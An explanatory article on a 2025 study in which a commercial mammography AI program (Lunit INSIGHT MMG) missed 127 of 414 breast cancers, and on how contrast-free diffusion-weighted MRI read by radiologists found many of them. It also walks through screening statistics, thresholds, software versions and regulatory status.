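# The study in which AI missed 127 of 414 breast cancers on mammograms, and what contrast-free MRI found

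## What was reported, and the terms needed to read it

In January 2026, EMJ published *AI Misses Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers, Study Finds*, a news report for healthcare professionals. It described a study in which a commercial artificial intelligence (AI) program read the mammograms, or breast X-rays, of 414 women with breast cancer and missed 127 of the cancers (30.7 percent). Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, call such software AI-CAD, where CAD is short for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores them. Two radiologists then looked at MRI scans made without an injected contrast agent and found most of the cancers the program had missed. La Radiologia Medica published the study, by Kim and colleagues, online in 2025 under a title that begins *Added value of diffusion-weighted imaging*. Diffusion-weighted imaging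 (DWI) is an MRI technique that shows how freely water moves in tissue.

### Misreadings of the headline

"One in three" is a share of the breast cancers in this group of women. It does not measure how AI tools perform on lung, skin or any other cancer, or how every AI tool for mammography performs. Kim and colleagues ran one program, which a commenter quoting the paper on the forum Hacker News identified as version 1.1.7.0 of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, made by the South Korean company Lunit. Several people in that thread, which the site frontpage reproduces, objected to the bare "AI" in the headline because only one program was tested. One of them said nobody would test two men and then publish a headline about male radiologists.

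The study counted a cancer as missed if the program failed to rate it as suspicious or put its mark in the wrong place. Every woman in the study already had a diagnosis that pathologists had confirmed, and the researchers looked back at mammograms and MRI scans from before her operation, according to ReachMD's *Enhancing Breast Cancer Detection with Diffusion-Weighted Imaging* (2025). A miss therefore did not mean that a woman was told she was healthy or had some other disease. *Long-term prognostic implications of AI-detected versus AI-undetected breast cancers on mammography* (2026), another study of Lunit's software, uses much the same definition.

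Radiologists often use "missed" differently. In *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, a missed cancer is one that a radiologist can find in hindsight on an earlier mammogram that a colleague had read as negative. About a third of newly diagnosed breast cancers are visible in this way. That figure is close to the 30.7 percent of cancers the AI missed only by coincidence, because the third comes from earlier mammograms that people had read as negative, while the 30.7 percent comes from a program's reading of mammograms of women with known cancer.

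The AI read only the mammograms, and two radiologists read the MRI scans. The MRI results therefore did not change the number of cancers the AI missed, which remained 127. EMJ wrongly reported that the researchers had tested the AI on both mammograms and breast MRI scans. A few paragraphs later, it correctly described the AI reading the mammograms and the two radiologists reading the DWI, as ReachMD also does. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Standalone diffusion-weighted imaging for detecting missed breast cancers*, a conference abstract on the same work, write only of cancers that AI-CAD misses on mammograms.

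The program read X-rays and the radiologists read MRI images, so the study could not show that the radiologists outperformed the program. Two readers in the Hacker News thread misunderstood this. One thought the program was poor at reading MRI images, and the other thought the study could show, at most, that two radiologists outperformed one model.

### How a mammogram is made

To take a mammogram, a technologist places the breast on a flat support and lowers a clear plastic plate that presses it to an even thickness of a few centimetres. An X-ray tube sends a brief, low-dose beam through the breast, and a detector on the far side records how much of the beam reaches it. The usual examination includes two such images of each breast. The craniocaudal view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique view is taken at an angle, from the middle of the chest towards the armpit. AI programs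 can score the views separately, as in an example case from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

Fat absorbs little of the beam and looks dark. Glandular and fibrous tissue absorbs more and looks white, and so does a tumour. What makes this awkward is that each point of the picture records only the total absorption along one line through the breast. In symbols, a beam that enters with intensity I₀ leaves with intensity

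I = I₀ × e^−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …)

where each x is the thickness of a layer of tissue and each μ is how strongly that tissue absorbs X-rays. The order of the layers makes no difference to the sum. A tumour near the plate and the same tumour near the support therefore leave the same trace, and a three-dimensional breast becomes one flat image.

Invented but plausible values show how this affects a tumour's visibility. Suppose μ is 0.5 per centimetre for fat, 0.8 for glandular tissue and 0.85 for a tumour, and the breast is pressed to five centimetres. In pure fat, a tumour one centimetre thick raises the sum from 2.5 to 2.85. In pure glandular tissue, the same tumour raises it from 4.0 to 4.05, a seventh as much. Overlap can also produce a false alarm, because in an otherwise fatty breast about 1.2 centimetres of healthy glandular tissue raises the sum as much as the tumour did in fat.

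The second view helps because structures that overlap when seen from above may separate when seen at a slant. Some overlap remains, and *Enhancing breast cancer detection with AI for early diagnosis and recurrence prediction*, a 2026 review, lists it as a common limitation of two-dimensional mammography. Digital breast tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, reduces overlap further. The X-ray tube swings through an arc and takes a series of pictures, from which a computer reconstructs thin slices of the breast. The review cites a meta-analysis in which tomosynthesis with AI assistance found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 screenings than two-dimensional mammography.

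Radiologists describe findings using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a shared vocabulary that the American College of Radiology introduced in the early 1990s. Its terms include masses, asymmetries, calcifications (specks of calcium) and architectural distortions (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern). *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* explains that radiologists also assign a category from 1, for a negative examination, to 6, for a cancer already confirmed by biopsy.

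The same vocabulary covers breast density, the amount of white glandular and fibrous tissue in the image. It has four categories:

- A: almost entirely fat
- B: scattered areas of dense tissue
- C: heterogeneously dense, with enough white tissue to hide small tumours
- D: extremely dense

"Dense breasts" normally means category C or D. Density describes how a breast looks on an X-ray, and can't be judged from its size or how firm it feels. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that mammography's sensitivity falls by around 40 percent in extremely dense breasts, and that the US Food and Drug Administration now requires imaging facilities to tell women about their density.

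Some breast cancers are mammographically occult, meaning that radiologists cannsee them on a mammogram. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* gives their share of all breast cancers as anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The miss rate for any reader of mammograms, human or software, therefore depends partly on how many occult cancers a study includes.

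### Invasive cancer and ductal carcinoma in situ

Most breast cancers begin in the ducts that carry milk or the lobules that make it. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells have not broken through the wall of the duct. Doctors call this stage 0. Once the cells grow into the surrounding tissue, the cancer is invasive and its stage runs from 1 to 4, according to ecancer, a cancer news site. Invasive cancer can spread to the lymph nodes and beyond, so a delay in finding it can be fatal.

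The two also tend to look different. DCIS often appears on a mammogram as a cluster of calcifications without a lump. When it does not calcify, a mammogram may show nothing. In a German study that AuntMinnieEurope covered, MRI found one such case in a woman with category D density whose mammogram had been negative.

Whether a study includes DCIS affects what its miss rate means. Missing an invasive cancer is nearly always harmful, but missing DCIS is not always, because some cases would never become invasive, though doctors cannot reliably tell in advance which ones. For this reason, the Korean team whose work ecancer reported counted only invasive cancers.

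### Sensitivity, specificity and recall

A cancer test can give a false negative, clearing a woman who has cancer, or a false positive, flagging a woman who does not. According to RSNA, false negatives in AI mammography lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, and false positives lead to more women coming back for further tests. The counts below are from an invented example of a test on 10,000 women.

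| | Test flags her | Test clears her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Has no cancer | 398 | 9,552 | 9,950 |
| Total | 438 | 9,562 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false-negative rate is the share the test misses, here 10 of 50, or 20 percent, so the two always add up to 100 percent. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the test clears, here 9,552 of 9,950, or 96 percent. Recall means calling a woman back for more tests after a screening mammogram. If the clinic recalls everyone the test flags, the recall rate is 438 in 10,000, or about 4.4 percent, and only one in eleven of the recalled women has cancer.

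A false-negative rate is the share of cancers a test misses, and it is easy to mistake for the chance that a woman with a clear result has cancer. In the table, the test misses 20 percent of cancers, but only about 0.1 percent of the women it clears (10 in 9,562) have cancer. The 30.7 percent in the EMJ report is likewise the share of cancers the AI missed.

Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of a test. A Hacker News commenter showed this with a one-line program that answers "true" for every patient. It detects 100 percent of cancers, but it would also recall all 9,950 healthy women in the table. Overall accuracy, the share of women a test classifies correctly, can be just as misleading. A test that cleared all 10,000 women would be right 99.5 percent of the time but would find no tumours.

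Human readers also make both kinds of error. AuntMinnieEurope shows a mammogram that three years of follow-up confirmed as normal. Six of ten readers marked a spot on it for recall when working without AI, and two of the ten did so with AI assistance.

Kim and colleagues could fill in only the top row of such a table. The program flagged 287 of the 414 cancers and missed 127, a sensitivity of 69.3 percent. The study included no women without cancer, so the second row is empty and neither specificity nor recall rate can be calculated.

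### Women in screening and women with a diagnosis

Screening means examining women who have no symptoms to find the few who have cancer. The German programme invites women aged 50 to 69 without any suspicion of breast cancer every two years, and two readers look at each mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists detect more breast cancers*. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls* reports that screening with digital mammography has reduced mortality by 20 to 35 percent among European women in that age group.

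Cancer is rare among women who attend screening. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* covers a study by Yun-Woo Chang's team in Seoul, who analysed how Lunit's software had read the screening mammograms of 24,543 women. Of these, 148 had cancer, about six in every 1,000. The software's sensitivity was 89.9 percent, so it missed 15 cancers. Its specificity was 94.3 percent, so it flagged roughly 1,400 women who did not have cancer. There could be no such false alarms in Kim's study, because all 414 women had cancer.

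The cancers can also differ. A group of women with a diagnosis may include some who saw a doctor about a lump and others whose tumour was first seen on ultrasound or MRI after a normal mammogram. A program that reads only mammograms is unlikely to detect the second kind of tumour. In a screening study, by contrast, a cancer that no test finds and that causes no symptoms during follow-up is not counted, which makes sensitivity look higher than it is.

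If a woman has a clear mammogram but her cancer is found before her next scheduled examination, doctors call it an interval cancer. Screening trials have to wait for these cases to appear before researchers can work out how many cancers the screening missed. On 31 January 2026, the same month as the EMJ report, the Lancet published results from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial that counted interval cancers. Radiologists working with AI reached a sensitivity of 80.5 percent, against 73.8 percent for standard double reading without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The 80.5 percent describes radiologists and AI working together on women who mostly had no cancer, while the 69.3 percent describes AI alone on women who all had cancer, so the difference between the two figures would not measure anything.

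## How the AI scores a mammogram

Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the program in Kim's study, uses deep convolutional neural networks, a type of AI that learns to recognise patterns in images. A Hacker News commenter dated the study's version, 1.1.7.0, to around 2021, when the hospital also took the study's images. *AI-CAD-Guided Mammographic Assessment of Tumor Size and T Stage* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes the program in more detail. That study used a later version, 1.1.8.2, and compared the size of the program's marks with the size of the tumours on MRI.

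### From four X-ray images to a score

The program analyses the standard set of four images, two of each breast. Each image is stored as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network searches the grid with filters, which are small squares of numbers called weights. It lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and writes the total into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

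An invented example is a filter of three by three weights, with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight squares around it. Over even tissue, where every brightness value is 100, the total is 8 × 100 − 8 × 100 = 0. When the filter is centred on a speck with a value of 150 in the same tissue, the total is 8 × 150 − 8 × 100 = 400. The new grid stays near zero over even tissue and peaks at isolated bright dots, which is how calcifications look.

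A second layer of filters works on the grids from the first and can respond to combinations, such as several dots close together or lines that radiate from a dense centre. Each further layer takes in a wider area of the breast. According to Park and colleagues, the core of Lunit's network is ResNet-34, a widely used design with 34 layers. In a ResNet, a short stack of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on x + F(x). This helps preserve the original signal through many layers, which makes a deep network easier to train.

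An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network scores a mammogram with a known diagnosis, and the algorithm compares the score with the diagnosis and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of mammograms, the filters respond to whatever separated cancer from other tissue in those images. Earlier detection software, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved in 1998, looked for features that engineers had specified. It produced so many false marks that its value remained in dispute.

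Lunit's program gives each breast an abnormality score from 0 to 100 and marks the suspicious areas with a heat map or contour lines. The version that Park and colleagues used draws up to three nested contours, for scores of 10, 50 and 90. It also classifies the abnormality as a mass, calcification or both, and estimates breast density.

The default threshold is 10, and cancers that score lower count as missed. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study of version 1.1.7.2, describes marks that appear only at scores of 10 or more. The version that Park and colleagues used shows lower scores only as "low", so a radiologist cannot tell from the display whether a cancer scored 9 or 0.

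Lunit's brochure describes the score as the AI's level of confidence and warns that it does not measure severity. A score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of cancer. The chance of cancer at a given score also depends on which women the program examines. All 414 women in Kim's study had cancer, including any with a score of 5, whereas nearly all women with that score in a screening programme are healthy.

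Lunit's program accepts only mammograms and always returns the same kind of output, which researchers can compare with a threshold and with the position of a tumour. It is not a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, although one commenter in the Hacker News thread insisted that all AI today is of that kind. A general-purpose chatbot accepts almost any picture and a written question, and its reply can change with the wording of the question. Kim's result does not show how well a chatbot would read a mammogram.

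### What the program learned from

Park and colleagues report that Lunit trained the network on more than 200,000 mammography cases from South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom. Innolitics, whose website summarises FDA filings, lists past clinical mammograms and biopsy-proven records as the sources for the first version the agency cleared.

Many details of the model are not public. In its summary for the FDA's clearance of version 1.1.10 (FDA, 2026), Lunit lists an "updated AI model" among the changes but does not explain what is different about it, how many images it was trained on or what kinds of cancer they showed. The software is proprietary, so outside researchers can run mammograms through it and study the scores but cannot inspect the model's weights.

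Secrecy about the training images matters for a study like Kim's because the program may have trained on some of the study's mammograms. A network usually does better on images it has trained on, so an overlap would have improved the program's results, and on unfamiliar images it would probably have missed more than 30.7 percent of such cancers. That would not make the study meaningless, although one reader in the Hacker News thread thought it would. Lunit told the FDA that it had kept the images for its own test of version 1.1.10 entirely separate from the training data.

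### Moving the threshold

A threshold turns the score into a yes or no. With a lower threshold, the program catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

Real counts are available for Transpara, a rival program from ScreenPoint Medical. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, used it to score 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest rating, whereas a 10 on Lunit's scale is only just suspicious. Doctors diagnosed cancer after 937 of the examinations, through the screening or within the following two years. The figures below use the counts for version 2.1 of Transpara.

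| Scores that count as positive | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 778 | 159 | 11,827 | 83.0% | 89.9% |
| 9 and 10 | 833 | 104 | 23,318 | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 860 | 77 | 36,366 | 91.8% | 68.9% |
| 1 to 10 (everyone) | 937 | 0 | 116,772 | 100% | 0% |

Each lower threshold adds more false alarms per extra cancer caught than the one before. Also flagging examinations with a score of 9 catches 55 more cancers but adds 11,491 false alarms, or about 209 for each extra cancer. Also flagging those with a score of 8 catches another 27, with about 483 false alarms for each. The last row shows the result of flagging every patient, which misses no cancers.

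Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to compare programs without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Transpara 2.1 reached 0.928 on the Norwegian examinations.

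Not all users of Lunit's program keep the default threshold of 10. The news report *AI in Diagnostic Mammography Matches Radiologist Accuracy* covers a study of 1,063 women in which a positive result from version 1.1.7.1 required a score of at least 30.44. On the same images, that threshold misses at least as many cancers as a threshold of 10.

A threshold can also become unsuitable when the X-ray equipment changes. In a British study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade to the equipment tripled the share of women whom an unchanged commercial AI program would have recalled. The researchers lowered the recall rate from 47.7 to 13.0 percent by recalibrating the program's threshold.

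Kim's study included only women with breast cancer, so a lower threshold could have turned some of the 127 misses into detections without flagging any healthy women by mistake. The 69.3 percent sensitivity therefore applies only to the threshold the study used.

### What regulators allow it to do

Kim and colleagues measured what the program detected by itself, but the FDA has cleared it only as an aid. Under the April 2026 clearance, physicians look at its output after their own first reading of the mammogram. The FDA says the program does not replace a physician's complete review or clinical judgement, which can also take the patient's history into account.

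For the first US clearance, which the FDA's database dates to November 2021, Lunit tested the program both alone and as an aid to readers. In the reader study, 12 qualified readers interpreted 240 mammograms, and their AUC was 0.051 higher with the program's help, according to Innolitics.

Rules elsewhere are similar. Park and colleagues note that South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has approved the program. The program also carries the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, and Lunit (2025) describes it there as an adjunctive tool that supports physicians' readings. In a later product sheet, Lunit (2026) tells physicians to use it only after the first reading. According to the same sheet, Australia's regulator is reviewing the program's classification, and until the review ends Lunit can supply new Australian licences only for investigational use.

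When a hospital follows these instructions and the program misses a cancer, the radiologist, who has already examined the mammogram, gets no prompt to look again. The radiologist may have seen the cancer anyway, but a low score could wrongly reassure one who was in doubt. This is a form of automation bias, the term Larsen and colleagues use for too much trust in a machine's output.

Some screening programmes are testing larger roles for AI, such as replacing one of two human readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists still read every mammogram, but only one read those that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, while two read those it scored 10.

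### What changes from one version to the next

Several people in the Hacker News thread dismissed Kim's result because software from 2021 is old for AI. Larsen and colleagues tested whether a newer version of Transpara would miss fewer cancers. They ran version 1.7 and its successor, version 2.1, on the same 117,709 examinations from 47,840 women who attended two centres of Norway's national screening programme between 2009 and 2018. For version 2.1, ScreenPoint had changed the network's design and trained it on data from more clinics and more makes of X-ray machine. Clinics have been able to use this version since December 2024.

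The researchers counted 737 screen-detected cancers, which were found after radiologists recalled women following their mammograms, and 200 interval cancers. Both versions scored the same images, so the differences below come from the software.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
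| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false positives with a score of 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
| AUC for both kinds of cancer | 0.908 | 0.928 |

After the update, the number of screen-detected cancers without the top score fell from 95 to 48. One of the gains was a four-millimetre invasive tumour in a 53-year-old woman, whose examination score rose from 5 to 10. There was no gain among the interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly. Overall, the update brought the program closer to the radiologists' decisions. Larsen and colleagues could not tell how it would affect recalls in practice.

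A newer version of the AI can miss a cancer that the previous version caught, even when it does better overall. Of the screen-detected cancers, the new version raised 58 to a score of 10 and lowered 11 below it, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Of the interval cancers, it raised 23 and lowered 24. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the gains, although the new version may be better at recognising asymmetries. They were surprised that an update had lowered the scores of any screen-detected cancers.

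The researchers also think programs of this kind may be approaching a limit on what they can get from a mammogram alone. Both versions of Transpara gave the top score to the same 66 interval cancers, or 33.0 percent, and version 2.1 gave it to 44.5 percent in all. The researchers suggest that the share of interval cancers with signs an AI could find lies between those two figures. Two other commercial programs had reached AUCs of 0.928 and 0.921 on Norwegian screening data, much the same as Transpara 2.1.

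All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the program had marked the right spot, which Kim's definition of a detected cancer requires. The size of the gain can't be carried over to Lunit's software, which is a different program with different training. But if Lunit's updates follow a similar pattern, a newer version would find some of the 127 missed cancers, mostly those that a radiologist can see on the mammogram. It would help much less with tumours that are not visible on the mammogram.

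*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* covers the other main study of successive versions, by Taib and colleagues in 2025. The report concludes that accuracy can hold steady or improve across updates, provided someone keeps checking it.

Studies of Lunit's program have used slightly different versions of it. AuntMinnie reported that the Seoul screening study by Chang's team used version 1.1.7.1. Hall's *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* describes a study of invasive cancers that used version 1.1.7.3. Each group ran a single version on its own patients, so a difference between their results could come from the software, the patients or the threshold.

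The newest version in the FDA's documents is 1.1.10, which the agency cleared on 23 April 2026. Lunit tested it on 2,412 mammograms from 28 US facilities. At the default threshold, its sensitivity was 82.4 percent and its specificity 81.5 percent. The AUC was 0.910, but it fell to 0.873 when the measure included the location of the program's highest-scoring point, and to 0.817 when it was based on how well the program's mark overlapped the tumour. More cancers will therefore count as missed under a rule like Kim's, which also requires the right location, than under the score alone.

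The evidence that version 1.1.10 is more accurate than its predecessors is weak. Innolitics gives an AUC of 0.903 for the version that the FDA cleared in 2021, also on 2,412 mammograms. Lunit's stated goal was for the new version's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, to lie entirely above 0.903. Lunit recorded the goal as achieved, but the interval it reported runs from 0.896 to 0.925, which does not meet the goal as worded. The test supports the claim that the new version is about as good as the old one, which is all that this type of clearance requires.

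In November 2026 Lunit introduced a tool that lets clinics track the program's performance on their own patients. The tool is useful, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026), because a validation study measures performance at only one point in time, while software, X-ray machines and patient populations keep changing.

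## How the study counted 127 missed cancers

Kim and colleagues wanted to examine the cancers that AI-CAD misses in newly diagnosed women and to find out how well DWI detects those cancers on its own. Kim and Kim gave the same two aims in their conference abstract, which ESMO Open, a journal of the European Society for Medical Oncology, published in 2025 as number 489P. They explained that they did the work because few studies had examined how AI-CAD may miss breast cancers on mammograms. Both aims concern only cancers, so the researchers did not need to include women without the disease.

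### The 414 women

The study was retrospective, meaning the researchers used existing images. Every woman had both mammography and MRI before surgery, according to ReachMD. EMJ adds that the women had recently been diagnosed, had a mean age of 55.3 years and all came from a single institution, which it does not name.

Because Kim's study selected women with cancer, every woman in it added to the estimate of sensitivity. At the cancer rate in the Seoul screening study by Chang's team, researchers would need to screen about 69,000 women to find 414 cancers.

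However, the selection rules affect the miss rate. Many hospitals do not give every breast cancer patient an MRI. If doctors ordered the scans mainly for women with dense breasts, or with tumours that were hard to see on the mammogram, the group would have a higher share of difficult mammograms than breast cancer patients in general. The requirement for surgery could also raise the miss rate, because women whose cancer has already spread widely often have no operation, and their tumours tend to be large and easy to see.

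Age may also matter. Kim's patients were almost five years younger on average than the women in the Seoul study, whose mean age was 60 according to AuntMinnie. Breasts usually become less dense with age, which makes older women's mammograms easier to read.

In another study of Lunit's program, Park and colleagues were measuring the program's marks, so they excluded five patients whose scores were below 10. The same rule would have removed almost all of the 127 missed cancers from Kim's study.

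The mix of tumour types also affects the result, but neither EMJ nor ReachMD reports how many of the 414 women had DCIS.

### What counted as a detection

The study counted a tumour as detected only if the AI gave a suspicious score and marked the right place. A tumour with a score of 80 and a mark in the wrong part of the breast therefore counted as missed, as did a tumour with a score of 6.

Nearly all the misses came from low scores. A commenter in Liquidity's Hacker News thread quoted a sentence from the paper about two cancers that scored above 10 but that the program did not locate correctly. The program must have missed the other 125 because their scores were too low. If the researchers had ignored location, the program would have missed 125 of 414 cancers, or 30.2 percent instead of 30.7 percent.

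The location rule stops lucky hits from counting as detections. A harmless spot can raise the score for a breast while the tumour elsewhere in it goes unmarked. Without the rule, that false alarm would look like a success in a study where every woman has cancer. The commenter who quoted the sentence called such a case a double failure, since the program misses the cancer and also marks healthy tissue as suspicious.

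The rule also makes up for a small part of the study's lack of women without cancer. A program that gave every breast a score of 100 and placed its mark at random would detect all 414 cancers by score alone, but it would miss most of them once location counted. Researchers would still need women without cancer to identify a program that marked the whole of every breast.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that when a breast contains more than one tumour, the AI's result for the whole breast can differ from its results for the individual cancers. This happened in five breasts, which had eight cancers between them. At a threshold of 10, the AI would have flagged all five breasts for recall. But it put four of the eight cancers in the wrong place, and five would not have led to a recall on their own scores. The AI failed to locate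 13 (4 percent) of all the cancers in that study.

Whether location should count depends on how a clinic uses the program. If the clinic uses it only to decide who comes back for more tests, a mark in the wrong place may do little harm, because the clinic will take further images and may find the tumour anyway. If a radiologist uses the marks as prompts, a wrong mark draws attention away from the cancer. The FDA has cleared Lunit's program for use as a prompt, so the stricter rule, which counts location, suits it.

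The study counted 414 cancers in 414 women, which suggests that the researchers counted one cancer per woman. Some women have several breast tumours, and the program might mark the largest one but miss the others, so counting every tumour could have given a different miss rate.

### The margin of error

A different 414 patients from the same hospital would have given a miss rate slightly above or below 30.7 percent. The size of this chance variation depends on the proportion p and the number of patients n, through the standard error:

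SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The AI missed 30.7 percent of the 414 cancers, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 26.2 to 35.1 percent. "Nearly one-third" is a fair description of the result, but the data would also fit a true rate not far above one in four.

This interval accounts only for chance. The miss rate could fall outside it with another group of women, another threshold or another version of the software. Four times as many patients from the same hospital would halve the interval's width but would not reduce those other uncertainties.

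### Dense breasts and small tumours

Kim and colleagues looked for features that the missed cancers had in common. Dense breast tissue and a tumour size of 2 centimetres or less stood out, according to both EMJ and ReachMD. EMJ reports that the program was nearly five times more likely to miss the small tumours, but gives no figure for density.

"Five times more likely" is probably a loose paraphrase of an odds ratio, the measure that studies of risk factors usually report. The odds of a miss are the number of missed cancers divided by the number of detected ones, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. When misses are common, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the miss rates.

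The example below uses the study's totals of 127 missed and 287 detected cancers, but the split is invented to show the difference. In it, half the tumours measure 2 centimetres or less.

| Tumour size | Missed | Detected | Total | Miss rate | Odds of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm or less | 96 | 111 | 207 | 46.4% | 0.86 |
| More than 2 cm | 31 | 176 | 207 | 15.0% | 0.18 |

The odds ratio for missing small tumours compared with large ones is (96 / 111) / (31 / 176), or 4.9, but the miss rate for small tumours is 3.1 times the rate for large ones. If the published "five times more likely" is an odds ratio, readers who take it literally will overestimate the effect of size, though a threefold difference is still large.

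ReachMD calls density and size "predictors", which suggests that the researchers used logistic regression. This method estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. With two factors, the model is

ln(odds of a miss) = a + b × small + c × dense

where "small" is 1 for a tumour of 2 centimetres or less and 0 for a larger one, and "dense" is 1 for a dense breast and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio for a small tumour is e^b, so an odds ratio of 5 corresponds to a b of about 1.6. A small tumour in a dense breast has both disadvantages, and the model multiplies the two odds ratios.

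Holding density constant matters because women with dense breasts may also have had smaller tumours. In that case, some of the difference found in a simple comparison of small and large tumours would be due to density rather than size.

Two centimetres is the upper limit of T1, the smallest of the main size categories for staging invasive breast cancer. Screening aims to find tumours while they are still this small, but the program was more likely to miss these than larger ones.

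### Cancers that radiologists could and could not see

A commenter in Liquidity's thread, citing the paper, wrote that two breast radiologists had classed nearly half of the 127 missed cancers as occult, meaning not visible on the mammograms. The commenter also took two counts from a table in the paper, 285 visible cancers among those the program detected and 68 among those it missed. Subtraction leaves 2 occult cancers among the 287 detected and 59 among the 127 missed.

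| | AI detected | AI missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the mammogram | 285 | 68 | 353 | 19.3% |
| Occult | 2 | 59 | 61 | 96.7% |
| All cancers | 287 | 127 | 414 | 30.7% |

The figures are second-hand but consistent with each other. The 59 occult cancers are 46.5 percent of the misses, which matches "nearly half", and the 285 visible cancers fit within the 287 that the program detected.

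The program missed about one in five of the cancers radiologists could see (95 percent interval, 15.2 to 23.4 percent) and almost every cancer they could not. Another commenter in the thread, who had developed an AI product for mammograms, estimated that such software finds 80 to 85 percent of the cancers a very thorough, experienced radiologist would find, and about two-thirds of all cancers. Kim's figures are 80.7 and 69.3 percent. The agreement is weak evidence because the commenter already knew the study's overall result.

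The 30.7 percent rate includes the occult cancers, so it is the relevant figure for a woman in a group like this one who wants to know whether an AI reading of her mammogram would reveal a cancer. The 19.3 percent rate is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how much better the software could become at reading mammograms. Better software might find many of the 68 visible cancers, but finding most of the 59 occult ones would require a different kind of image.

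Occult cancers made up 14.7 percent of the cancers in the study, within the published range of 9 to 30 percent. If the program kept the same miss rate for each kind of cancer, its overall miss rate would be 26.2 percent in a group with 9 percent occult cancers and 42.5 percent in a group with 30 percent. That difference would come entirely from the mix of cancers.

Other studies have found that AI can detect a larger share of occult cancers than the 2 of 61 (3.3 percent) it detected in Kim's study. AI-CAD detected 6 of 31 (19.4 percent) in *Exploring the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), and the figure in *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* is 31.3 percent.

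A difference in how the researchers defined "occult" could explain much of this gap. If a team relies on the report a radiologist wrote before the diagnosis, its occult group will include tumours with faint signs that the radiologist overlooked, and a program can find some of those. If radiologists instead look again knowing that the woman has cancer, they will spot many of the faint signs and class those tumours as visible, so the occult group will contain only tumours with almost no trace on the mammogram. The commenter who supplied the counts wrote that the radiologists in Kim's study did know about the cancers, which would fit the low figure of 3.3 percent.

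Hindsight would also affect the miss rate for visible cancers. If 20 of the 68 missed cancers had been visible only to someone who knew where to look, excluding them would leave 48 misses among 333 visible cancers, or 14.4 percent.

### What a study of cancers alone cannot measure

The 127 missed cancers are false negatives, though one person in the Hacker News thread wrote that the study had none because every woman had cancer. The study included no healthy women, so it could not measure specificity or the recall rate.

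Kim's study would give the same result for two programs that each missed 127 of the 414 cancers, even if one flagged 5 percent of healthy women and the other 40 percent. Among 10,000 healthy women, the first would cause 500 needless recalls and the second 4,000, which no screening programme could accept.

The study also could not show how often the program is right when it flags a woman. In Chang's screening study, Lunit's software flagged 1,535 women, and 8.7 percent of them had cancer.

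One commenter expected the same AI to score much better in real life, where most women are healthy. Adding healthy women would raise its accuracy but would not change the share of cancers it misses. At the specificity and cancer rate in Chang's study, its accuracy would be about 94 percent.

The researchers could have used the scores for the women's opposite breasts to estimate how often the program raises false alarms, because most women with breast cancer have it on one side only. EMJ and ReachMD report no such estimate. It would be an imperfect substitute for a study of healthy women, because women with breast cancer differ from the average woman at screening in age and breast density.

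Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, patients and referral habits, and equipment alone can change an AI program's scores. EMJ reports that Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their study was limited by using a single site and including no women without cancer, and called for prospective trials at several centres. In a prospective trial, researchers enrol women before anyone knows which of them have cancer, so they can count false alarms as well as misses.

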